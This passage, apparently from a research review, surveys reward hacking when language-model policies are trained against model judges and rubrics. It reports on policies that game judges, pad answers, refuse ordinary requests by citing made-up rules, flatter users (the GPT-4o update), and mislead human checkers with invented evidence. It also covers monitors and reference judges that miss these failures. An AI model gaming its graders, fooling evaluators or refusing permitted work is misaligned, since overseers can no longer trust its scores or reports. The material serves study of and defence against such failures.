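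Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more precise account for mathematics questions with reference answers. A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the expected number of rewarded attempts per training step the exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Exposure is N × p × FPR, where N is the number of answers per step (256 in the paper's runs), p is how often the starting policy writes the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. If the policy writes a pattern in 3% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is 4.6. If the policy writes another pattern in only 0.5% of its answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is 1.2, so the policy should learn the first pattern sooner.

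The policies exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern they exploited first had the highest exposure, but in only six did it also have the highest acceptance rate. Exposure scored 0.974 at separating exploited from unexploited patterns, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's ordinary accuracy scored 0.379, although that comparison covers only four judges.

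Lyu and colleagues also repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison, in which a fine-tuned judge was more accurate than its untrained version but trained a worse policy. On hard questions, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the untrained one in one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted one worthless pattern on 63% of problems and another on 61%, while the untrained judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. These results make luck a less likely explanation for the original finding, although the untrained judge was not safe either.

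In these runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote the patterns by itself, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of them. Without that fine-tuning, no exploit took hold within 300 training steps. A capable policy in a longer run may find exploits without such examples, as the Llama policy did.

### A result that points the other way

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning. Its judges learned to compare short stories, and those that reasoned first were more accurate at every size. But judges that gave only a verdict trained the better-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. An intermediate checkpoint of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better-rated policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

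The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The reasoning judges in this study were trained with reinforcement learning alone, as were the ones that failed in Liu and colleagues' study. The studies also used different evaluators. The evaluator in this one was a Qwen3 model that, like the more successful judges, gave verdicts without reasoning. When the researchers showed 80 pairs of stories to a larger Qwen3 model, it preferred the policy trained by a verdict-only judge in 42 of them, or about half.

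So in both studies, the judges most like the evaluator seemed best. High ratings also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, the policy trained with a verdict-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line.

### When the evaluator has the same weakness

Developers often check for reward hacking by having a second judge score the policy's answers. Using the earlier notation, in which a score is true quality plus bias plus noise, the second judge's average score changes during training by

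Δr_true + ΔB_eval

where B_eval is the evaluating judge's own bias. Suppose a trick lowers the true quality of answers by 0.2 and adds 0.5 to the training judge's score. If it also adds 0.5 to the evaluator's, both scores go up by 0.3 and the run looks like a success. If it adds only 0.1 to the evaluator's, that score goes down by 0.1 and reveals the problem. A falling score from a second judge is therefore fairly good evidence of reward hacking, but a rising one is weaker evidence of improvement.

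*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far judges share such weaknesses. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and trained on its own preferences. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct. Zhou then gave the answers to judges not used in the training. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted.

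| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen, Gemma and Llama, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

The larger Qwen judge accepted fewer wrong answers than the small one, but the share it accepted rose almost as much. Training against the three-family panel did not help either. The policy learned to write answers that all three judges accepted, and the share of wrong answers accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

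Zhou had prevented the policy from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. When the policy reasoned normally and got most questions right, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy was only about 9 points. The judge did much better when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the policy's, accepting only 1.2% of wrong answers. This didn't require a stronger model, but it does require a single answer to match, and there isn't one for a question about chest pain.

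Judges also make the same mistakes when no policy has been trained to exploit them. A panel whose members share errors is therefore equivalent to a smaller number of independent judges, which can be calculated with the same formula used for overlapping rubric criteria. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

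More capable judges still seem to share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that accurate frontier judges shared even more of their errors, including judges from different developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper models built to make decisions. Their errors remained correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher tier, and the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors of one of the cheaper models, even at high reasoning effort. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that shared errors inflate scores, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. This happens most when the judge and the model it grades come from the same provider or family.

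These correlations come from fixed sets of items, so they don't measure how well an exploit learned in training carries over to another judge. They suggest that choosing an evaluator from another developer reduces the problem without removing it. Liu and colleagues found the refusals by reading answers, and human evaluators can catch a failure this obvious without a large sample.

### What a stronger judge does buy

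Weak judges are still a poor choice. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics against judges from several families, without giving the judges a reference answer. Late in training, the strongest judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted 47–54% of wrong answers, while the others accepted 76–99%. The policies' accuracy on separate questions stayed flat under the strongest judge but fell under weaker ones, in one case from 33% to 2%.

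The stronger judge prevented most of the damage, but no combination of policy and judge raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. Rewarding answers that matched the reference raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy could improve more than it did with the judges. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with that reward.

All the judges in that experiment are old and gave their verdicts without reasoning. The two judges that the refusals fooled date from 2025. Newer models may do better. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted almost none of 14 known tricks, but they tested it only on that fixed list and did not train a policy against it. The Llama policy needed hundreds of steps to find a trick that worked despite explicit warnings to the judge, and a list of known tricks would not have included it.

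The way a judge is asked to grade can also make it harder to game. Liu and colleagues asked their reasoning judges for one overall score, and tried rubrics only with judges that didn't reason. A reasoning judge that marks separate criteria would probably have caught the refusals, because a refusal would fail a criterion such as telling the patient when to call an ambulance. But a stronger judge only applies the rubric more accurately. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against their strong judge, its medical answers still came to contain more false claims.

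## Checking whether a rising score means better answers

A training judge's score can rise because the answers improved or because the policy learned to exploit the judge's errors. To find out which happened, developers need a measure that training does not reward. Some measures, such as word counts, cost almost nothing but mostly show that something has changed. More expensive ones, such as paying experts to read the answers, come closer to showing whether the change is good.

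### Signs in the answers themselves

Every training log already records the length of the answers. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. In science they grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times. Answers grew more with the weak judge in both fields, but they also grew in the runs where the reference judges' scores kept rising, so length alone doesn't show whether answers got better. A longer reply about chest pain may include a question about the symptom that changes the urgency, or it may only add more caveats.

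The share of answers that reach the length limit is worth tracking separately from average length. In *Rubric Dropout*, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on science prompts eventually hit the limit on every answer. Average length can't rise after that, so a flat graph of it can be falsely reassuring.

Those answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. A program can catch this by counting how many answers to unrelated prompts share an opening line, a closing line or a set of headings. It would have caught the policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line.

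A fall in the policy's entropy is a more general sign of lost variety. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token gets all the probability. Over steps 300 to 600 of the science run, entropy averaged 0.295, compared with 0.347 for a policy trained with rubric dropout, a remedy that leaves random criteria out of the reward. But entropy also falls when a policy becomes rightly confident, and it may not fall if the policy learns to flatter users in many different ways.

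*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) introduces TRACE, another check for policies that reason before answering. It relies on the observation that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the task. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at successive points and measures how much reward the policy can already earn at each. A policy that is using a loophole earns a high reward early, even if nothing in its full reasoning looks suspicious. TRACE detected loophole use over 65% better in mathematics than a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning, and over 30% better in coding than a 32-billion-parameter one. It is less clear what the method would show on open-ended requests, because an honest reply about chest pain might earn most of its points after very little reasoning.

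Reading a sample of answers takes an hour or two. If a trick appears in 5% of answers, a random sample of 50 will contain at least one example 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). If it appears in 1%, the chance is about 40%. The highest-scoring answers are the best to read, since a trick that works will be more common among them. The reader still has to recognise the trick, which can take expertise. Noticing a wrong dose takes medical knowledge, for example, although anyone can spot a refusal that cites a made-up rule.

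### An agent that reads the training log

A habit that every recent answer shares can look normal until those answers are compared with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues built an agent to make that comparison. It reads a log of the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores at each training step. It can sample answers from any step, run its own Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses. In successful cases, it compares early and late answers to find a suspicious feature. It then counts that feature at several steps in between and looks more closely where the count rises.

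Wang and colleagues tested the agent on the six runs in which a policy had exploited a bias they had planted in the judge. The log did not separate the planted bonus from the rest of the score. The table compares the agent's estimates of when hacking began with the researchers' own. The range after each of the researchers' estimates covers the twelve combinations of thresholds they tried.

| Tasks and planted bias | Hacking began at step | Log-reading agent | Claude Code with Opus | Fixed monitor |
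|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, closing phrase | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | no alarm |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | no alarm |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | no alarm |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

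The log-reading agent was off by an average of 20 steps, and its estimate fell outside the range in only two runs, by five and six steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, was off by an average of 46 steps with Opus and 33 with the same Qwen model as the log-reading agent, so the specialised tools and instructions seem to help. The fixed monitor judges three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, but it has no tools for comparing steps. It raised no alarm in half of the runs, and showing it the scores did not help.

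Having the agent read one log cost about five cents, so there is little reason not to try it. But its false-alarm rate is unknown, because all six runs it was tested on contained hacking. Wang and colleagues also had two runs in which the policy never exploited the planted bias, but they don't report testing the agent on those. The agent also read logs of complete runs. During a live run, it wouldn't yet have the late answers that make a habit obvious.

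The agent could also name the wrong cause. When the judge favoured particular words in HealthBench answers, the agent's evidence included "feel free", part of the planted bias, but the agent labelled the problem as growing length. A developer who acted on the label alone would have penalised length and left the bias in place. The planted biases also leave visible patterns in the text, and an agent that counts phrases would probably have more trouble with a policy whose answers just contain more false claims.

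### Comparing the policy with itself

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge at all, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable those answers are for the same policy when it sees the rubric and when it sees only the prompt. The gap is

Δ = average of [ ℓ_prompt(o) − ℓ_rubric(o) ]

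Here o is an answer written with access to the rubric, and each ℓ is the average log-probability per token of that answer. Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.8 with the rubric and 0.6 without it. The gap is log 0.6 − log 0.8, or about −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.13. A gap of zero would mean that the policy writes the same way with or without the rubric.

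The measure depends on the policy writing good answers when it can read the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with the weak judge. Their panel of three reference judges gave the answers written with the rubric an average reward of 0.81 in medicine and 0.67 in science, with little change during training. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 and 0.65 with the rubric, more than the trained policy scored without it at any checkpoint. The gap therefore measures the distance to a good and fairly stable target. A trick that raises only the training judge's score should not bring the policy closer to that target.

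Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate highly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint and so gave no reason to stop early.

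The timing also held up in larger policies trained with the weak judge:

| Policy | Panel's reward peaked at step | Gap closest to zero at step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 400 | 325 |

Checkpoints chosen by the gap had a panel reward at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for those chosen by the training judge's reward. The gap was clearly the better criterion, although stopping late lowered panel reward fairly little.

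Answers grew most with the weak judge, but in those runs the gap stopped shrinking partway through. This suggests that longer answers and more predictable boilerplate aren't the only reason the gap shrinks.

The more serious weakness is that the target is an answer that satisfies the rubric. The gap can therefore show that a policy has stopped learning what the rubric rewards, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop would have trained to the end, even though judges without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained policy's answers.

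### A second judge during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, a second, stronger judge grades the policy every 20 steps. The training judge is GPT-4o-mini, and the reference judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least twenty times as much per token. Both judges grade the same answers with the same rubrics. The prompts and rubrics come from outside the training data and, for the medical policies, are taken from the hard subset of HealthBench, which has 1,000 prompts.

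The protocol tracks four numbers:

- the reference judge's score;
- the gap between the two judges' scores;
- the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the reference judge rejects;
- the training judge's score on the training prompts.

The third number covers all the credit an answer receives, unlike the exploitation rate, which covers only credit gained since the previous checkpoint.

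In the main medical run, Qwen3-8B was trained without any remedy against hacking. At first both judges' scores on the HealthBench prompts rose, so the policy was probably improving. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The final reference score was therefore about 28%, roughly three points below its peak, so most of the widening came from the training judge scoring more leniently. On the training prompts, the training judge's score averaged 98% over the last 200 steps, which would have looked like a great success.

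At step 600, the training judge credited 87.7% of the positive criteria, while the reference judge credited 48.7%. Only the training judge gave credit on 41.5% of criteria, and only the reference judge did on 2.5%, so almost all of the training judge's errors were cases of giving credit when it shouldn't have.

The reference score also fell in science and with smaller policies. The late scores in the table are averages over steps 400 to 600.

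| Policy | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The peak is the highest of about thirty noisy measurements, so comparing it with a later average exaggerates the fall. That could explain part of the three-point drop in medicine, but not the drops of 16 to 22 points in science.

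### What a fixed bias can and cannot do

The evidence that the policy is hacking comes from how the judges' scores change. A gap between the scores isn't enough by itself, because the reference judge may be biased too.

Both scores include the same true quality, so the gap between them is the difference between the judges' biases. If each bias adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, the gap stays the same throughout training, so the biases can't make one score rise while the other falls. The reference score can then fall only if the true quality falls.

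If the training judge always gave, say, 1.5 times as many points as the reference judge, the gap between their scores would widen whenever both rose, even without any hacking. But this proportional difference could not make one score rise while the other fell. A falling reference score is therefore more worrying than a widening gap.

The reference score can also fall while the answers improve, because the same bias in the judge can affect the score more as the answers change. Suppose the reference judge marks down long answers. As the answers get longer, the length penalty might increase by five points while their true quality rises by two. The reference score would then fall by three points, about as much as in the medical run.

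*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its test can't exclude this. It cites the kinds of criteria the training judge over-credited and the late answers' reliance on templates as evidence that the policy was hacking. Both are consistent with a real decline in quality, but neither measures quality directly. Expert comparisons of answers from steps 240 and 600 would be a better test, but the study collected no human ratings.

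The protocol also can't detect a trick that fools both judges, such as the refusals that fooled GPT-OSS-120B. It is more likely than the self-internalization gap to detect a rubric gap, because its physicians' rubrics differ from the training rubrics, and an answer written to satisfy the training rubrics may not meet a physician's criteria. But a fault that neither set of rubrics covers won't lower the answer's score.

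Grading with the reference judge costs little compared with training. Grading 1,000 answers every 20 steps comes to 30,000 gradings over 600 steps. If each grading uses 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the total is about $720 at the prices *Rubric Dropout* lists for the judge, which are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

### When people do the checking

A reference judge stands in for human judgment. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used human judgments to test whether a model judge's rising scores for essays meant that the essays were improving. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 served as both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay and suggested changes, the author revised it, and the cycle repeated five times. No model's weights changed, so any hacking came from the exchange between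 author and judge.

They started from 23 essays by real applicants and varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. They hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities, who used the same rubric as the judge. Three annotators scored each version, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge gave the revised essays much higher scores than the annotators did, and the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising on only one part of the rubric, grammar and punctuation. In one example, about a student who leads a choral speaking team, the judge's mark for style rose from 5 to 9, although the later revisions mostly added general remarks about leadership to the ending. The problem was milder with GPT-4.

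The gap between the judge's scores and the annotators' was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. A separate copy of the judge, which saw each essay alone and without the discussion, gave scores that stayed close to the annotators'. Developers who let a model revise its own work can therefore get a more reliable score from a copy of the judge that hasn't seen the earlier rounds. This helps less in reinforcement learning, where the judge usually already sees each answer without that history, and the policy can still learn to write answers the judge overrates.

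People can also be fooled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Both tasks have known answers, so they could count how often people approved a wrong one. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar answers and the other on general votes between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

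Thirty-five people checked answers about the passages, and 10 students checked programs. They had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program and earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether the original or the trained model had written what they were checking. On both tasks, reinforcement learning raised the checkers' approval but barely changed how often the model was correct.

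| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance at judging answers. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and some passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. The detector had been nearly perfect at finding flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on this model.

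The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the reward was chosen to imitate their checks, so a policy that learned to pass simple tests was bound to get past many of the evaluators. The passage results are more worrying because they came from ordinary reward models. But the evaluators had only three minutes to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the models are now several generations old.

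More recent evidence from experts is more encouraging. Experts in the research-plan study by Goel and colleagues had far longer for each comparison and noticed a weakness in the new plans that the training judge had missed. But the study had no answer key, so we can't tell how often the experts approved a plan that would have failed. Together, the two studies suggest giving evaluators enough time and specific claims to check, such as the dose in a medical reply, as well as asking which answer they prefer.

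### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI learned how misleading user approval can be when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and explained what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

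According to the second post, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish the weights, but made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main signal and 0.3 higher on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.10 lower. With equal weights, it is 0.05 higher, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

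Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so the company had no data to support their impression. It released the new version and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well in a test of whether users like it, even if it becomes less honest. The testers, whose judgments were less directly tied to that reward, did notice the problem.

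OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models before release. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good.

### An order of checks and a stopping rule

For a rubric-trained policy, a developer could run the checks in this order:

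1. Before training, set aside two batches of prompts with rubrics from a different source, one for use during the run and one for the end. Choose a reference judge from a different developer than the training judge.
2. At every step, log answer length, the share of answers at the length limit, entropy, and the share of answers with the same opening or closing line.
3. Every 20 steps, save a checkpoint and have the reference judge grade the first batch. If that costs too much, compute the self-internalization gap instead.
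4. Every 100 steps, read 50 of the highest-scoring answers next to early answers to the same prompts, and run a log-reading agent.
5. At the end, compare the best checkpoint with the untrained policy on the second batch, using judges without a rubric and then people who know the subject. Neither should know which policy wrote which answer.

The run should stop when the reference score has been clearly below its best value for three gradings in a row, even if the training judge's score is still rising. How large a drop counts as clear depends on the number of prompts. If the score difference between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, its average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so a two-point drop is a reasonable threshold. With 368 prompts, as in the science runs, the threshold would be about three points.

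In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, this rule could not have stopped training before step 300, and it would probably have taken longer because the fall was slow. The developer would then go back to the checkpoint from about step 240. Waiting for three low gradings wastes some computing time, but it keeps one unlucky measurement from ending a good run.

The run should also stop as soon as a reader finds a trick becoming more common in the high-scoring answers, whatever the reference judge's score. The numerical test would not have stopped training of the policy that learned to refuse ordinary requests, because its reference score was still rising.

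The final comparison needs enough pairs to distinguish a real preference from chance. With 100 independent pairs, chance gives a standard error of five percentage points, so the developer should treat the trained policy as better only if the experts prefer it in at least 60. If they prefer the untrained policy, the developer can try an earlier checkpoint. If they prefer the untrained policy to every checkpoint, stopping sooner won't help and the developer has to change the grader.

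## Making the grader harder to exploit

The right fix depends on what the policy exploited. A judge that accepts empty answers needs different training. If the rubric omits a serious fault, it needs a criterion for that fault, because a better judge would still be grading against the same rubric. Other remedies leave the judge and the rubric unchanged, and either vary what earns points from one training step to the next or limit how far training can go.

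### Training the judge on empty answers

After a policy collapsed into writing a stock opening phrase that earned full marks, Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge. They started from the 160,000 verdicts that Su and colleagues had collected, picked 20,000 of the questions, and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically announces what the problem asks for, and labelled it as an incorrect answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples to produce a judge called Master-RM.

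Master-RM accepted 0.1% of empty responses on average, compared with 1.1% for Su and colleagues' judge, which was trained from the same base model without the extra examples. The highest rate for any one response on any one test set was 2.9%, down from 11.5%. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples, and some, such as a lone colon, look nothing like an opening sentence, so Master-RM learned something more general than a list of phrases.

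The judge's agreement with people barely changed (a kappa of 0.90 against 0.91), even though the extra wrong answers could have made it too strict. On a hard public test for judges that use reference answers, its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 82.5% for the judge without the extra examples. The method needs only 20,000 short completions from a cheap model and one pass of fine-tuning. Nobody has to label the completions, because a sentence that only announces a plan doesn't answer the question, so it counts as wrong.

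These results come from fixed inputs, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments such tests did not predict which judge a policy would exploit. Master-RM also compares responses with a reference answer. In rubric training, graders usually err by giving credit for a criterion that the answer only partly meets. The same recipe might work there. For example, a developer could take a reply that tells the patient to call an ambulance and stop driving, delete the part about driving, and label the criterion as unmet.

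In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people mark answers against rubrics and fine-tuned a judge on those marks. This approach is more expensive, but they report that the fine-tuned judge worked better than an off-the-shelf one.

### Combining several judges

An ensemble, which combines several graders by averaging their scores or requiring them to agree, can be harder to exploit than a single grader. If three judges each accept a bad answer 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will accept it only 0.8% of the time. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

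Newer judges have not changed that conclusion. Zhou trained a policy against a panel of judges from three model families, and it learned to fool the whole panel. Asking one judge several times is even less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues took the majority of five reasoned verdicts from the same judge, one judge became somewhat harder to fool and another became much easier to fool.

A panel of three also triples the compute needed for grading, and its judges can no longer serve as independent evaluators. A developer with three good judges may do better to train against one and use the other two to check the result.

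### Penalties for known tricks

He and colleagues also add criteria to their training rubrics to try to stop reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* describes these as a fixed set of negative criteria that penalise known failures. In the chest-pain rubric, such a criterion might deduct points from a reply that praises its own thoroughness.

He and colleagues' full method raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points on the AdvancedIF benchmark, where an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. The extra criteria account for only part of this gain, because the method also includes a trained rubric writer and the fine-tuned judge. But they report that each component helps, based on tests that removed one at a time.

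A penalty also has to be larger than what the trick earns. If padding meets three extra criteria worth 2 points each, a 4-point penalty still leaves the padded answer 2 points ahead.

This remedy is easy to apply, but someone has to notice the trick first, and the judge has to be able to recognise it. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale rewrote their standard judge's instructions to target the false refusals, but the judge still approved them. Ryu and colleagues' two general criteria, which penalised unnecessary material and false claims, hardly changed the result. Penalties probably work best on tricks specific enough for a program to detect, such as a stock closing line. Even then, the policy may switch to a different line with the same effect on the judge.

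### Criteria from comparing excellent answers

A rubric can also fail because it gives a good answer and an excellent one the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that this is where a grader's accuracy matters most. (They are not the team behind *Generative Verifiers*.)

Their argument ranks the original policy's answers by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The grader may put the answers in the wrong order, but its scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. If training finds the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the average true quality of its answers is

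∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [ β (e^(1/β) − 1) ]

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer that the grader scores at u. The exponential gives most of the weight to high scores. With β = 0.1, an answer scored 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one scored 0.5.

The table compares three graders using the formula. The first ranks every answer correctly, and each of the other two reverses the order of half the answers. The original policy's average quality is 0.5. A smaller β makes training optimize more strongly for the grader's score.

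| Grader's mistake | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worse half in reverse order | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Better half in reverse order | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The grader's mistakes on worse answers hardly matter, because the trained policy seldom writes such answers. When the grader makes mistakes on better answers, quality first rises and then falls back toward its starting point, much as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

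The formula assumes that a score depends only on true quality, so equally good answers must get the same score. This excludes cases like the flattering answer that scored 0.7 when three equally good ones scored 0.6. The theorem explains why ranking errors near the top are harmful, but it doesn't cover a grader that rewards something unrelated to quality.

To reduce errors near the top of the score range, Zhang and colleagues collect answers from strong models and score them with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to reflect the difference between them. The cycle repeats with the new rubric. In one medical case, two excellent answers tied until a new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned.

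They tested the rubrics by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table shows win rates against Qwen's own post-trained version of the model, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winner.

| Rubric | Health, win rate | HealthBench score | Finance, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% |
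| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% |

Excellent answers clearly made better material than good ones, but the refined rubrics were still weak at telling excellent answers apart. On pairs of strong answers, they agreed with GPT-4.1 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for rubrics written from the prompt alone. (Ties counted as errors, which is partly why both figures are below half.)

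The method may also do little about rubric gaps. Revisions that added penalties came more often from good answers (56.5%) than from excellent ones, probably because excellent answers contain fewer faults to penalise. Comparing excellent answers shows what else an answer could include, but a policy that pads its replies is already rewarded for including more.

Another weakness is how the points are combined. Zhang and colleagues use a weighted average, which they acknowledge isn't the best choice, and mention an alternative from *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) that allows nonlinear dependencies between criteria. Such a rule could, for example, give no points for completeness to any answer that makes a false claim.

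### Why later runs still showed hacking

In longer training runs by Zhang and colleagues, policies trained with the simpler rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained with the most refined rubrics declined much later. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rubric-based rewards substantially reduce over-optimisation, but these runs support only the claim that better rubrics delay it. The delay is useful if developers stop training before the decline.

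Mahmoud and colleagues later found plenty of hacking, as did *Rubric Dropout*, even though both used training rubrics from RubricHub, whose builders had already added criteria by comparing two of the best answers. Differences between the set-ups of these two studies and that of *Chasing the Tail* could explain much of the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues started from a base model that won only 10.8% of its health comparisons. It had a lot of room to improve, so real improvements could outweigh the grader's errors for a long time. Mahmoud and colleagues started from a model that its developer had already trained as an assistant.

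The studies also used different evaluators. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, while a smaller model from the same family gave the rewards. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of the rubrics, as Gao and colleagues had done by treating one model's scores as the truth. But if GPT-4.1 overlooks a fault, its rubrics will omit it, and GPT-4.1 won't penalize it when comparing answers. The later studies used judges from other developers, which are more likely to notice such a fault.

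### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a rubric for gaps before any policy trains on it. A language model reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but still fail the task. The attack succeeds if the answer gets full marks and a second judge, which can't see the rubric, agrees that the answer has a serious defect. A repair model then rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the flawed answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer confirms that the new version keeps the other valid criteria.

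In the simplest example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. The attacker's answer names Paris but places it in Asia, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

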